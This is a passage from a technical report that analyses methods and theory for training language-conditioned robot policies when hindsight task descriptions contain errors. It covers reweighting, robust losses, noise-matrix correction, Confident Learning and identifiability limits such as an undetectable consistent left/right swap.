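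A direct trial wouldn't be difficult to set up. It would use relabelled trajectories with a known share of false descriptions, and compare dropping the same number of pairs by raw loss, by the difference $\Delta$, and at random. The random condition would control for dataset size, since smaller datasets usually give worse policies. Recording how jerky the dropped trajectories were would also help. If the 50-step example is realistic, dropping by raw loss would remove many correct pairs from the hardest tasks and leave a good part of the false ones.

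## Reweighting pairs, robust losses and correcting descriptions

Dropping the pairs with the highest losses treats all suspicious pairs alike and discards their trajectories. Training can instead give a doubtful pair less weight, use a loss that limits the influence of any one target, or replace the description. Some of these methods use information from outside the data, such as a trusted set or known error rates, which lets them handle the consistent swap of left and right in Case B. The main experiments on these methods used image classifiers and date from 2016 to 2019, so their accuracy figures matter less now than the conditions each method needs.

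### Weights from a trusted set

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, define the best weights as the ones that make the trained network do well on a small trusted set. If $\ell_i$ is the loss of training example $i$, and $\ell^v_j$ is the loss of trusted example $j$ out of $M$, then

$$\theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta), \qquad w^* = \arg\min_{w \ge 0} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell^v_j(\theta^*(w))$$

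Solving this exactly would mean training a whole network for every candidate set of weights. Ren and colleagues instead approximate it in each mini-batch:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch of trusted ones.
2. Compute the gradient of each training example's loss, which gives the direction in which that example would move the parameters.
3. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the trusted batch.
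4. Set each training example's weight to the dot product of its gradient with the trusted gradient, or to zero if the product is negative.
5. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and update the network on the weighted batch.

A positive dot product means a small step to fit the training example would also lower the loss on the trusted set. The procedure takes about three times as long as ordinary training. It doesn't need a list of possible labels, so it works unchanged on free-form descriptions.

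Suppose a policy told to "open the left drawer" is equally likely to choose either drawer. Training on a trusted pair with that description raises the probability of choosing the left drawer. Training on a right-drawer trajectory with the same description lowers that probability, so the trajectory's gradient points the opposite way and it gets zero weight. In Case B, all 200 drawer pairs would get zero weight at this choice, whereas small-loss selection would keep them all. The policy would then have to learn what "left" and "right" mean from the trusted pairs alone.

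This is less reliable for whole trajectories. In the earlier 50-step example, only two steps depend on the description. On the other 48, a wrongly described trajectory moves the parameters in much the same direction as a trusted one, because the robot reaches and grips the same way whichever drawer it opens. If each of those 48 steps adds 0.03 to the dot product and each of the other two subtracts 0.5, the total is +0.44, and the wrongly described trajectory keeps a positive weight. Computing a separate weight for each step would avoid this and keep the useful motor data.

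Ren and colleagues tested the method on photographs with 40% wrong labels. When the wrong labels were spread evenly over all classes, reweighting with 1,000 trusted images raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.0% to 86.9%. But random weights, which used no trusted images, reached 86.1%, so most of that gain did not come from finding errors. The trusted set mattered more when all the wrong labels were for the same class. Random weights then reached 69.5%, while reweighting with ten trusted images per class reached 86.7%. Even so, stopping ordinary training early and then fine-tuning on the same trusted images reached 85.2%.

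A trusted set can be small. In the single-class condition on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by only two points with 15 trusted images in total, and stopped improving beyond 100. For descriptions of behaviour, the situations the set covers probably matter more than its size. Ren and colleagues' derivation shows that a trusted example most influences training examples with similar inputs. In Case C, where all the errors come from one camera position, trusted pairs from the other four positions might therefore have little effect on those errors. A few trusted pairs for each of the 50 combinations of task and position would add up to a few hundred.

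*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) uses the trusted set to learn a general weighting rule instead of a separate weight for each example. A small network with one hidden layer takes an example's loss and returns a weight between 0 and 1. When label errors were evenly spread, the network learned to give less weight to examples with higher losses. On Clothing1M, a million shop photographs with labels derived from sellers' text, the weight first rose with the loss and then fell, which favours examples that are somewhat difficult but probably correctly labelled.

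Because this rule uses only the loss, it has the same problem with jerky but correctly described trajectories. It should help to give the rule $\Delta$, the difference between the losses with and without the description, as its input instead. The rule still couldn't solve Case B, where true and false pairs have equally low losses. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) analyses a version that has no fixed rule and carries each example's own weight over from one update to the next.

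### Losses that limit the effect of a bad target

Without a trusted set, one can change the loss. The gradient of log loss is largest on examples whose labels the network gives a low probability. This helps the network learn difficult examples, but it also makes the network memorise wrong labels faster.

A symmetric loss, which RIL-Co uses for two classes, also works for more. For any prediction $f$, its values over all $c$ possible labels add up to the same constant $C$. Suppose a share $\eta$ of labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other classes. The expected loss for an example with true label $y$ is then

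$$(1-\eta)\,L(f,y) + \frac{\eta}{c-1}\sum_{k\neq y} L(f,k) = \left(1 - \frac{\eta c}{c-1}\right)L(f,y) + \frac{\eta C}{c-1}$$

The errors only rescale the loss and add a constant. If the scaling factor is positive, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the true labels. With ten classes, this requires an error rate below 90%. If error rates differ between classes, the guarantee needs further conditions, including that a perfect classifier exists and that each class's correct label is more common than any single wrong one. Case B violates the second condition.

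Mean absolute error, $2 - 2f_y$, is symmetric, where $f_y$ is the probability given to the label. But networks learn slowly with it, as Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) show in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. On correctly labelled CIFAR-100 images, a network trained for 2,000 epochs with mean absolute error peaked at 38.3% accuracy, while log loss reached 39.9% after seven. They therefore propose a compromise:

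$$L_q(f,y) = \frac{1 - f_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

This loss approaches log loss as $q$ approaches 0, and it is proportional to mean absolute error at $q = 1$. Its gradient is the log-loss gradient multiplied by $f_y^{\,q}$, so it gives less weight to labels to which the network assigns low probability. A truncated version ignores any label whose predicted probability is below a threshold $k$.

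A policy's training target is an action the agent actually took. If the policy gives that action a low probability, the description may be false, or the action may be correct but rare. For example, in five out of 100 drawer trajectories, a robot might lose its grip on the handle, reopen the gripper and try again. The table compares this recovery with a decisive step under a false description, using the probabilities from the 50-step example.

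| Step | Probability of the action taken | Share of the log-loss gradient kept, $q = 0.7$ | Share kept with truncation at $k = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary movement | 0.82 | 87% | 87% |
| Decisive step, false description | 0.05 | 12% | 0% |
| Recovery from a lost grip, true description | 0.05 | 12% | 0% |

The loss treats the last two rows the same way, so a policy trained with it might never learn to recover from a slip. But the policy still learns from the ordinary steps of a falsely described trajectory, whereas dropping the pair would discard them.

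A possible remedy is to apply the robust loss to the description instead of the actions. This would mean scoring how well each of several candidate descriptions explains the trajectory, converting the scores to probabilities, and applying $L_q$ to the probability of the teacher's description. This makes the wrong label the target again, but it requires a set of candidate descriptions.

The formula also requires a probability for each action in a finite set, so the many robot policies that output continuous movements would need a different bounded loss.

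### Correcting for known error rates

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, keep every example and correct the loss for the rates at which one label turns into another. They collect these rates in a matrix $T$, where $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of class $i$ gets label $j$. With the ten tasks of the running example in the order left drawer, right drawer, other eight, the matrices are

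$$T_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.033 & \cdots & 0.033 \\ 0.033 & 0.7 & \cdots & 0.033 \\ \vdots & & \ddots & \vdots \\ 0.033 & 0.033 & \cdots & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & \\ 1 & 0 & \\ & & I_8 \end{pmatrix}$$

$I_8$ is the identity matrix for the eight tasks that the teacher in Case B always describes correctly, and the blank entries are zero.

Backward correction multiplies the vector of losses, one for each possible label, by $T^{-1}$. In Case A, the corrected loss of a trajectory labelled "left drawer" is 1.45 times its loss under that label, minus 0.05 times its loss under each of the other nine. The negative terms cancel the contribution of the wrong labels when averaged over many pairs. In Case B, $T_B$ is its own inverse, so the corrected loss of a trajectory labelled "left drawer" is its loss under "right drawer", and all 200 false pairs become correct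 training examples.

Knowing $T$ is therefore enough to correct the labels of a teacher who is always wrong in the same way. But if the teacher swaps left and right half the time, the two drawer rows of $T$ are identical, so $T$ has no inverse and the labels contain no information about which drawer the robot opened.

Forward correction leaves the loss alone and passes the network's predictions through $T$ before comparing them with the noisy label:

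$$\ell^{\rightarrow}(x,\tilde y) = -\log \sum_{j} T_{j\tilde y}\,\hat p(j \mid x)$$

In Case A, a classifier that is certain of the left drawer ends up predicting that label with a probability of 0.7 and each of the others with 0.033. Patrini and colleagues found that forward correction worked better than backward correction. But Zhang and Sabuncu point out that forward correction doesn't prevent memorising. A large enough network can still reduce the loss on a wrong label from 3.4 to 0.36 by predicting the wrong class with certainty.

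Both formulas correct a target, so a policy that takes the description as an input needs a different version. One option is to treat the true description $d$ as unknown and average over the possibilities:

$$-\log \sum_{d} P(d \mid \hat d) \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, d)$$

$P(d \mid \hat d)$ is the probability that $d$ is the true description when the teacher wrote $\hat d$. In Cases A and B these probabilities equal the entries of the matrix, because the tasks are equally common. The average has to run over whole trajectories, because the true description does not change within a trajectory.

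In the 50-step example, the falsely described trajectory has a loss of 3.0 at each of the two decisive steps under the given description and 0.1 under the true one, so the true description makes the trajectory about 330 times more probable. With the error rates of Case A, the odds from the matrix alone are 21 to 1 for the given description. Combining the two gives odds of about 16 to 1 for the true description, so most of the gradient trains the policy on the true description. This only works once the policy has learned roughly what the words mean.

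The matrix for a new teacher is unknown. Patrini and colleagues estimate it by training a network on the noisy labels and taking its predicted probabilities for examples that certainly belong to their class. Without true labels to identify these examples, they use the ones the network is most confident about. In Case B, this method would produce a matrix showing no label errors, because the network is equally confident about the swapped labels.

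A trusted set is a more direct route, because one can count the errors. In Case B, ten checked drawer pairs, all with left and right exchanged, would reveal the pattern. Reweighting with those ten pairs would suppress the 200 false ones, whereas the matrix would correct them. Shu and colleagues' comparison includes a method of this type, Gold Loss Correction. With 40% of image labels flipped to similar classes, it scored 88.9% on CIFAR-10 and 62.2% on CIFAR-100. Meta-Weight-Net scored 87.5% and 58.6%, and the method of Ren and colleagues scored 85.7% and 51.0%.

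Using the matrix also requires assuming that errors depend only on the true class. In Case C they depend on the camera, so a loss corrected with one matrix for the whole dataset would be right on average but wrong for the fifth camera position. A separate matrix for each position would solve this, but someone would first have to suspect that errors vary with camera position.

Free-form language is a bigger obstacle. If 1,000 descriptions are nearly all worded differently, the matrix has about a million entries and almost no data for any of them. "Pull the left handle" and "open the left drawer" would also be separate labels, though both may be true of the same behaviour. Grouping the descriptions into ten tasks reduces the matrix to 100 entries, few enough to estimate. But the groups lose whatever else the descriptions contained, and a vague description such as "open the drawer" belongs to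 two groups. Smaller matrices for single attributes, such as one for left and right and another for colours, might keep more detail.

### Confident Learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use a classifier's probabilities to find individual wrong labels and to estimate how often each class turns into each other class. Applied to descriptions, the method again needs groups of sentences that amount to tasks, plus a classifier that predicts the task from the trajectory. It then works as follows:

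1. Split the data into parts, four in most of the experiments. Train a classifier on all but one part, let it predict the labels of the part left out, and repeat for each part. Every example then has out-of-sample probabilities, from a classifier that never trained on it.
2. For each label $j$, compute a threshold $t_j$, the average probability of $j$ over all the examples that carry it:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p(j \mid x)$$

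3. For each example, find the labels whose probability reaches their own threshold. If there are several, take the most probable.
4. Flag the example if that label differs from the one it has.

Each class has its own threshold because a fixed cutoff would favour classes about which the classifier is generally overconfident. If no label reaches its threshold, the example is not flagged.

In Case A, a classifier that has learned the proportions gives the left drawer a probability of 0.7 on every left-drawer trajectory and 0.033 on the others. Of the 100 pairs labelled "left drawer", 70 are correct, so the threshold for that label is $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.033 = 0.5$. If a right-drawer trajectory has this label, the classifier gives "right drawer" a probability of 0.7, which is above the "right drawer" threshold of 0.5, so the method flags the pair. In this idealised case, the method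 finds all 300 errors and the correct task for each.

The margin shrinks when the teacher often confuses two labels. If a teacher swaps left and right 45% of the time, the true drawer has a probability of 0.55 and the threshold is 0.505, so small errors in the classifier can hide a false label. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error if the classifier's mistakes are small enough, no example reaches the threshold for more than one label, and each label is more probable for examples of its own class than for those of any other class. In Case B, the classifier learns the swapped labels from the other parts of the data, so it agrees with every drawer label and flags nothing.

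On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, dropping the flagged images gave 86.7% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for ordinary training and 62.9% for co-teaching. With 20% wrong labels, the method found 86% of the errors, but 33% of the images it flagged were correctly labelled. When Northcutt and colleagues checked 500 flagged images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, 58% had some problem with their label, including images that fit several labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors flagged on CIFAR-10 didn't closely match the ones humans recognise.

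In product reviews, the wrongly flagged reviews included sarcastic ones, which the simple classifier labelled by their literal meaning. Similarly, if a robot opens a drawer by hooking a finger under its edge, the trajectory may look unlike every other drawer trajectory, and the classifier may confidently assign it to another task.

### Votes among similar trajectories

Neighbour voting dispenses with the classifier. An encoder turns each trajectory into a vector, called an embedding, so that similar trajectories lie close together, and the labels of a trajectory's nearest neighbours vote on its own. In the audit by Holk and colleagues, which they call Multimodal Probabilistic Fusion (MMPF), the share of the vote for task $y$ on trajectory $i$ is

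$$p(y \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in N(i)} w_{ij}\,\mathbf 1[\tilde y_j = y]}{\sum_{j \in N(i)} w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $N(i)$ contains the 30 nearest neighbours, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two embeddings, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades. The audit also measures how close the trajectory is to the average embedding of each task. It does this separately for each camera and for the robot's joint readings, and gives less weight to a source whose evidence is spread over many tasks.

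In Case A, a left-drawer trajectory whose 30 neighbours all show the same behaviour gets about 21 votes for "left drawer" and one for each of the other nine tasks, so the correct label wins clearly despite the 30% error rate. In Case B, all 30 neighbours have the same wrong label, so the vote is unanimous and wrong, and more neighbours or a better encoder wouldn't help.

For Case C, the result depends on which trajectories the encoder places close together. If it groups them by behaviour and ignores the viewpoint, about 24 neighbours have the right label and six share the wrong one. If it groups them by camera position, all the neighbours of a trajectory from the fifth position also come from that position and have the same wrong label. The task averages reduce this problem somewhat, because four fifths of the trajectories in each average come from the other positions.

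The vote needs a list of tasks, so Holk and colleagues suggest pooling votes across descriptions with similar sentence embeddings. LEMoN, one of the methods they compare with their own, already uses neighbours among both the inputs and the label texts. Relying on similar descriptions makes sense for paraphrases but is risky when a small change in wording changes the task. "Open the left drawer" and "open the right drawer" differ by one word, and many sentence encoders would place them close together.

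### Dropping a pair or correcting its description

Confident Learning and neighbour voting both suggest a new label for each pair they flag, and the user has to decide whether to accept it. Correcting the description keeps motor data that would be lost by dropping the pair, but a mistaken correction can turn a true description into a false one.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 descriptions are false, and a filter matches the rates Northcutt and colleagues measured on images: it flags 86% of the false descriptions, and 67% of those it flags are false. It flags about 257 pairs, 172 false and 85 true. Suppose also that the proposed description is right for 90% of the 172 and necessarily wrong for the 85.

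| What happens to the flagged pairs | Trajectories left | True descriptions | False descriptions | Error rate among descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Dropped | 743 | 715 | 28 | 4% |
| Corrected | 1,000 | 870 | 130 | 13% |
| Kept with a blank description | 1,000 | 715 | 28 | 4% |

Correction yields 155 more true descriptions than dropping, and 102 more false ones. In general, if a share $q$ of the flagged pairs is false and the proposal is right for a share $c$ of those false pairs, correction reduces the number of errors only when $c > (1-q)/q$. At $q = 0.67$, the proposal has to be right for about half of the false pairs. At $q = 0.5$ or below, even perfect proposals can't reduce the number of errors.

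Correcting descriptions with a classifier may also replace scattered random errors, which training tolerates fairly well, with systematic ones. A classifier tends to make the same mistake on similar trajectories, so it could wrongly change the description every time the robot opens a drawer in an unusual way. Filtering again with the same classifier would not catch these errors, because the new descriptions are its own predictions.

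Leaving the description blank avoids this and keeps all the motor data, if the policy can train without an instruction. The policy learns nothing new about words this way, so the method suits skills where the movement is the hard part. Blank descriptions would have been an interesting third condition in Holk and colleagues' placing task, where deletion did worse than leaving the errors in.

One can also hedge between the old description and the new one. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, calls the classification version label refurbishment, where the target is a weighted average of the given label and the network's prediction. Two sentences have no average, but a policy can train on the trajectory under both, with the loss

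$$\beta\,\ell(e,\hat d) + (1-\beta)\,\ell(e,d')$$

where $d'$ is the proposed description and $\beta$ is the estimated probability that the original is true. When the estimate is close to 0.5, the policy learns to do the same thing in response to two different instructions. If those are "open the left drawer" and "open the right drawer", a blank description is the better choice.

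## Theory: which description errors can be detected from the data alone

Small-loss selection, neighbour voting and Confident Learning all find the random errors in Case A but miss the consistent swap of left and right in Case B. The theory explains why, and shows that no method could find the Case B errors from the pairs alone. Most published theorems concern classification. Nguyen and colleagues and Misra and colleagues analyse hindsight descriptions directly, but neither guarantee protects against false descriptions.

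### What a policy learns from noisy pairs

Suppose each trajectory $e$ has one true description $d$, and the teacher's errors depend only on $d$ and the starting state $s$, which includes what the camera sees. Let $T_s(d, \hat d)$ be the probability that the teacher writes $\hat d$ when the true description is $d$. This is the error-rate matrix that Patrini and colleagues use, except that it can vary with $s$.

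With enough data and a flexible enough network, maximum likelihood makes the policy reproduce the frequencies in its training data. When it receives $\hat d$ as an instruction, it therefore acts out the behaviours that the teacher attached to $\hat d$, in proportion to how often each one occurred:

$$\pi(e \mid s, \hat d) = \sum_d w_s(d \mid \hat d)\, P(e \mid s, d), \qquad w_s(d \mid \hat d) = \frac{P(d \mid s)\,T_s(d, \hat d)}{\sum_{d'} P(d' \mid s)\,T_s(d', \hat d)}$$

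Here $P(d \mid s)$ is the share of training trajectories from state $s$ that show behaviour $d$, and $P(e \mid s, d)$ describes how the robot moves when it does $d$. Nguyen and colleagues derive a similar formula for one-step tasks with a teacher who is always right. This report extends it to false descriptions using only Bayes' rule.

In Case A, the instruction "open the left drawer" gives the left drawer a weight of 0.70 and each of the other nine tasks 0.033, so the most probable behaviour is still the correct one. In Case C, when the policy's observations show that the camera is in the fifth position, all the weight goes to a wrong task. The weights depend on the local error rate and on how the errors are distributed among the wrong tasks, not on the overall error rate of 20%. If all ten tasks are equally common, the correct task keeps the largest weight up to a local error rate of 50%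 when the errors all go to one wrong task, and up to 90% when they spread evenly over the other nine.

Picking the most probable behaviour requires a policy that can represent several behaviours at once. Some robot policies output a single target position and are trained on squared error, so they learn the average of the target positions. Suppose the left handle is 20 cm to the left of centre, the right handle is 20 cm to the right, and the teacher's descriptions mix up the two 30% of the time. When told to open the left drawer, this policy reaches for a point 8 cm to the left of centre, where there is no handle.

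The weights also depend on how often the agent does each thing. Suppose it opened the right drawer 1,000 times and the left drawer 100 times, and the teacher confuses the two 10% of the time. The description "open the left drawer" then belongs to 90 trajectories that show the left drawer and 100 that show the right one. Given that instruction, the policy will open the right drawer slightly more than half the time. Hindsight data is prone to this problem because the agent chooses its own behaviour, and early in training it may repeat a few habits.

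### When the loss separates true descriptions from false ones

A classifier predicts the label from the trajectory, so it doesn't have this problem with frequencies. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, work out when it learns the correct labels, assuming that errors depend only on the true class. The classifier that minimises the expected log loss on noisy labels gives each label the same probability that the annotators did. It therefore predicts the true class of every input if and only if

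$$T_{ii} > T_{ij} \quad \text{for all } j \neq i$$

where $T_{ij}$ is again the probability that class $i$ gets label $j$. In other words, the correct label has to be more common than any single wrong one, though it doesn't need a majority.

Small-loss selection also requires $T_{ii} > T_{ji}$ for every other class $j$. Under the ideal classifier, an example of true class $j$ with the label $i$ has a loss of $-\log T_{ji}$, so this inequality gives the correct examples the lowest losses among all those labelled $i$. A real network only approximates the ideal classifier, but Gui and colleagues prove that the ranking still holds if each of the network's probabilities is off by less than $\tfrac12(T_{ii} - T_{ji})$. This margin is 0.33 in Case A, but only 0.05 if a teacher swaps left and right 45% of the time.

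The guarantee applies to comparisons between examples with the same label. Across labels, a higher loss may just mean the teacher is less reliable on that task. If the teacher swaps the two drawers 45% of the time but describes another task correctly 95% of the time, a correct drawer pair has a loss of 0.60 and a correct pair from the other task has a loss of 0.05. A single cutoff at 0.5 would drop every drawer pair, correct or incorrect.

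Gui and colleagues therefore rank images class by class, using each image's average loss over the whole of training. They tested this on CIFAR-10 after changing 40% of the labels in five of the ten classes to a similar class. About 95% of the images they selected had correct labels, compared with 91% for co-teaching. When they changed 50% or 60% of the labels in this way, the inequality no longer held, and wrongly labelled images could have lower losses than correctly labelled ones. Free-form descriptions make class-by-class ranking difficult because few examples share exactly the same description.

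The same reasoning carries over to policies if we use $\Delta$, the difference between the losses with and without the description. The following derivation is the author's own. For an ideal policy, the total loss of a pair is

$$-\log w_s(d \mid \hat d) - \log P(e \mid s, d)$$

The second term measures how unusual the movement is, which is why jerky trajectories look suspicious. An ideal policy that sees no description has a total loss of $-\log P(d \mid s) - \log P(e \mid s, d)$ on the same trajectory. Subtracting this cancels the second term and leaves

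$$H\,\Delta = -\log \frac{T_s(d, \hat d)}{P(\hat d \mid s)}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. Pairs with the same description and the same starting state share the denominator, so $\Delta$ ranks them by $T_s(d, \hat d)$, the quantity in the theorem for classifiers. Besides removing the effect of jerkiness, the subtraction removes the effect of how often the agent does each thing.

In the example with 1,000 right-drawer trajectories and 100 left-drawer ones, the weights alone give the true "open the left drawer" pairs a loss of 0.75 and the false ones 0.64. Selecting pairs by lowest raw loss would therefore keep the false ones first, even if all the movements were equally smooth. $H\Delta$ orders them correctly, with −1.65 for the true pairs and +0.55 for the false ones. This assumes that both policies are close to ideal, so the ordering fails if the policy ignores language.

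### Errors that vary with the situation

If errors depend only on the true task, the matrix for ten tasks has 100 constants. If they also depend on the image, each constant becomes a function of that image, as *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) points out. Case C is a simple example with five camera positions, but a captioning model's errors could depend on lighting, clutter or the colour of a handle.

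Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, analyse classification with errors of this kind. They define a relative signal strength for each input $x$:

$$\mathcal M(x) = \min_j \frac{\max_i \tilde\eta_i(x) - \tilde\eta_j(x)}{\max_i \eta_i(x) - \eta_j(x)}$$

where $\eta_i(x)$ is the probability that the true label is $i$, $\tilde\eta_i(x)$ is the probability that the observed label is $i$, and $0/0$ counts as infinite. When there is no doubt about the true label, this is simply the lead of the correct label over its nearest rival. It falls to zero if a wrong label is the most common. The signal strength is 0.67 throughout Case A, and 0.10 for a teacher who swaps left and right 45% of the time. In Case C, it is 1 in four camera positions and 0 in the fifth.

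Suppose the signal strength exceeds $\kappa$ on all but a share $\epsilon$ of the inputs. For $K$ classes and $n$ training examples, Zhu and colleagues prove that every method that sees only noisy labels has, in the worst case, an error rate above the best possible one by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\epsilon + \text{constant} \times \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}}$$

The first term doesn't shrink with more data. With ten tasks and 20% of the trajectories in a zero-signal region, as in Case C, it is 18 percentage points. The second term does shrink, but the number of examples needed to bring it down to a given value grows as $1/\kappa^2$ as the signal weakens. Compared with perfect labels, this means about 2.25 times as many examples in Case A and 100 times as many with 45% swaps.

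They also prove that training as if there were no errors comes close to this limit. The theorem assumes a classifier of limited complexity. Zhu and colleagues tested the idea with a linear classifier on image features learned without labels, which reached state-of-the-art accuracy on CIFAR-N, a version of the CIFAR images with human labelling errors. Co-teaching's large gains on CIFAR-10 seem to conflict with the theorem, but they probably arose because Han and colleagues trained deep networks that could memorise the wrong labels. On this reading, filtering protects a network from memorising scattered errors, but it can't recover the correct label where a wrong one is more common.

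In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) likewise find that, for two classes, the worst-case error is proportional to the average share of wrong labels. They conclude that learning from noisy samples is impossible without strong assumptions or some clean samples.

An example adapted from Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, shows why assumptions are necessary. Suppose the robot's trajectories in some badly lit scene all look alike, and the teacher describes 70% of them as "open the left drawer" and the rest as "open the right drawer". Perhaps the robot always opened the left drawer and the teacher was wrong 30% of the time. Or perhaps it opened the left drawer in 70% of the trajectories, and the teacher mislabelled 10% of those and 23.3% of the others. Both explanations predict the same 70/30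 split, so the error rates are not identifiable, meaning even unlimited data wouldn't determine them.

If errors depend only on the true class, one way to identify the error rates is to use anchor points, which are examples that certainly belong to their class. For errors that vary with the input, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, assume that similar inputs have similar error rates. Much recent work still makes simpler assumptions. For example, *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) assumes that errors depend only on the true class and that the transition matrix has its largest entries on the diagonal. Neither assumption holds in Case C if the policy can see the camera position.

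Another option is to collect several descriptions of each trajectory. Liu and colleagues show that three independent noisy labels per example suffice to identify the error rates if the labels are informative enough. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, drop that condition and find that $C$ classes require at least $2C - 1$ labels per example (19 descriptions per trajectory in the running example). To avoid collecting so many, they generate the extra labels from each example's nearest neighbours.

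Independence is hard to satisfy when a model writes the descriptions, because its errors must be unrelated from one description to the next, given the true description. If a captioning model always swaps left and right, asking it for 19 descriptions produces the same error 19 times. Different models may also make this mistake, and the descriptions of nearest neighbours will contain it too.

Even with independent labels, these results identify the classes only up to a permutation. The data can show that there are two kinds of drawer trajectory and how often teachers mix them up, but not which kind "left" refers to. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro note that a suitable constraint removes this ambiguity. A common constraint is that the correct label is more frequent than any wrong label, but Case B violates it.

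### Why nobody can detect a consistent exchange from the pairs

A short proof shows that no method will work in Case B. The argument is the author's own, though it is closely related to the permutation problem. It compares two worlds where the robot moves in exactly the same ways but people use the words differently.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What people mean by "the left drawer" | The left drawer | The right drawer |
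| The teacher | Always exchanges the two phrases | Always describes correctly |
| Description when the robot opens the left drawer | "Open the right drawer" | "Open the right drawer" |
| Description when the robot opens the right drawer | "Open the left drawer" | "Open the left drawer" |
| Correct response to "open the left drawer" | Open the left drawer | Open the right drawer |

The pairs are identical in both worlds, so a training method that uses only the pairs produces the same policy in both. Told to "open the left drawer", this policy opens the left drawer with probability $p_1$ and the right one with probability $p_2$. It succeeds with probability $p_1$ in World 1 and $p_2$ in World 2. Since $p_1 + p_2 \le 1$, it must fail at least half the time in at least one world. A larger network, more data or a better filter wouldn't change this, because the argument applies to any method that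 uses only the pairs.

Showing the agent the original requests doesn't help either. If 80% of requests in World 1 are for the left drawer, people there say "left" 80% of the time. People would also say "left" 80% of the time in a World 2 where they want the right drawer 80% of the time. We could tell the two worlds apart from the requests only if we already knew which drawer people usually want.

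Trusted pairs can distinguish a consistent exchange from independent errors, and a few may be enough. Suppose that before checking any pairs, we believe there is a 1% chance that the teacher always exchanges the drawers and a 99% chance that it makes independent errors 10% of the time. If we check three drawer pairs and all are exchanged, the odds become about 10 to 1 in favour of a consistent exchange. The difficulty is knowing which pairs to check. If the teacher is always wrong in a situation that makes up 1% of the pairs, a random sample of 100 pairs has about a 37% chance of including none of them.

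Prior knowledge of the words also breaks the tie. A policy built on a pretrained vision-language model may already associate "left" with the correct side. The false drawer pairs would then have high losses at the start of training, and they would need to be filtered out before the policy adapts to them. But if the teacher is a similar pretrained model, both models may make the same errors.

A weaker form of prior knowledge is the assumption that a word means the same thing everywhere. If the teacher correctly describes the robot pushing a block to the left, a policy could use that to work out what "left" means for drawers. This is consistent with the two-world argument, because the pairs alone can't exclude "left drawer" being an idiom for the drawer on the right. They are evidence against the exchange only if we assume that such idioms are unlikely. In the running example, this assumption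 doesn't help because none of the other eight tasks involves left or right.

A third way to distinguish the two worlds is to check whether the policy fulfils requests. If a person asks for the left drawer and marks the attempt as a failure when the right one opens, that single mark is enough. The check has to be independent of the teacher, because a model that labels the right drawer opening as "open the left drawer" would probably also mark the request for the left drawer as fulfilled.

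### What ADEL's convergence theorem covers

Nguyen and colleagues prove that an epoch-based version of ADEL converges on tasks that take a single action. The agent starts by choosing actions uniformly at random. In each epoch, it collects a new batch of described actions and fits its policy to the batch as well as possible. They assume unlimited data in each batch and a policy that can represent the best fit.

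Let $P^*(a \mid s)$ be how often action $a$ would be the right one from state $s$, taken over all the requests people make there, and let $P_n(a \mid s)$ be how often the agent takes it in epoch $n$. After $t$ epochs,

$$\left\| P^*(\cdot \mid s) - \frac1t \sum_{n=1}^{t} P_n(\cdot \mid s) \right\|_2 \ \le\ \frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}(s)} \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln |A|}{t}}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. To get $\sigma_{\min}(s)$, write the teacher's probabilities as a matrix with a column for each action and a row for each description, and take its smallest singular value. This is the least that the matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. It is close to zero when two different mixtures of actions would receive almost the same descriptions. Once the agent's overall frequencies are right, another round of training on the averaged behaviour gives it the right policy for each request.

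The proof tracks the KL divergence between $P^*$ and $P_n$. Each epoch reduces it by at least the divergence between the requests people make and the descriptions the agent's actions receive. The first divergence starts at no more than $\ln|A|$ and can't go below zero, so the descriptions have to match the requests more and more closely. Together with the singular value, this limits how far the actions can be from the right ones.

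The table applies the theorem to a choice between two drawers. The singular values and epoch counts are the author's own calculations.

| Teacher | $\sigma_{\min}$ | Epochs until the bound reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always names the correct drawer | 1 | 139 |
| Writes only "open the drawer" half the time | 0.5 | 555 |
| Writes only "open the drawer" nine times in ten | 0.1 | 13,863 |
| Always writes only "open the drawer" | 0 | Never |
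| Always exchanges left and right | 1 | The theorem doesn't apply |

Omissions reduce $\sigma_{\min}$ because they make the columns of the matrix more alike. If the teacher always writes "open the drawer" for either of two drawers, both drawers have the same column. The agent can then infer only that people want one drawer or the other, and any way of dividing its attempts between them fits the data.

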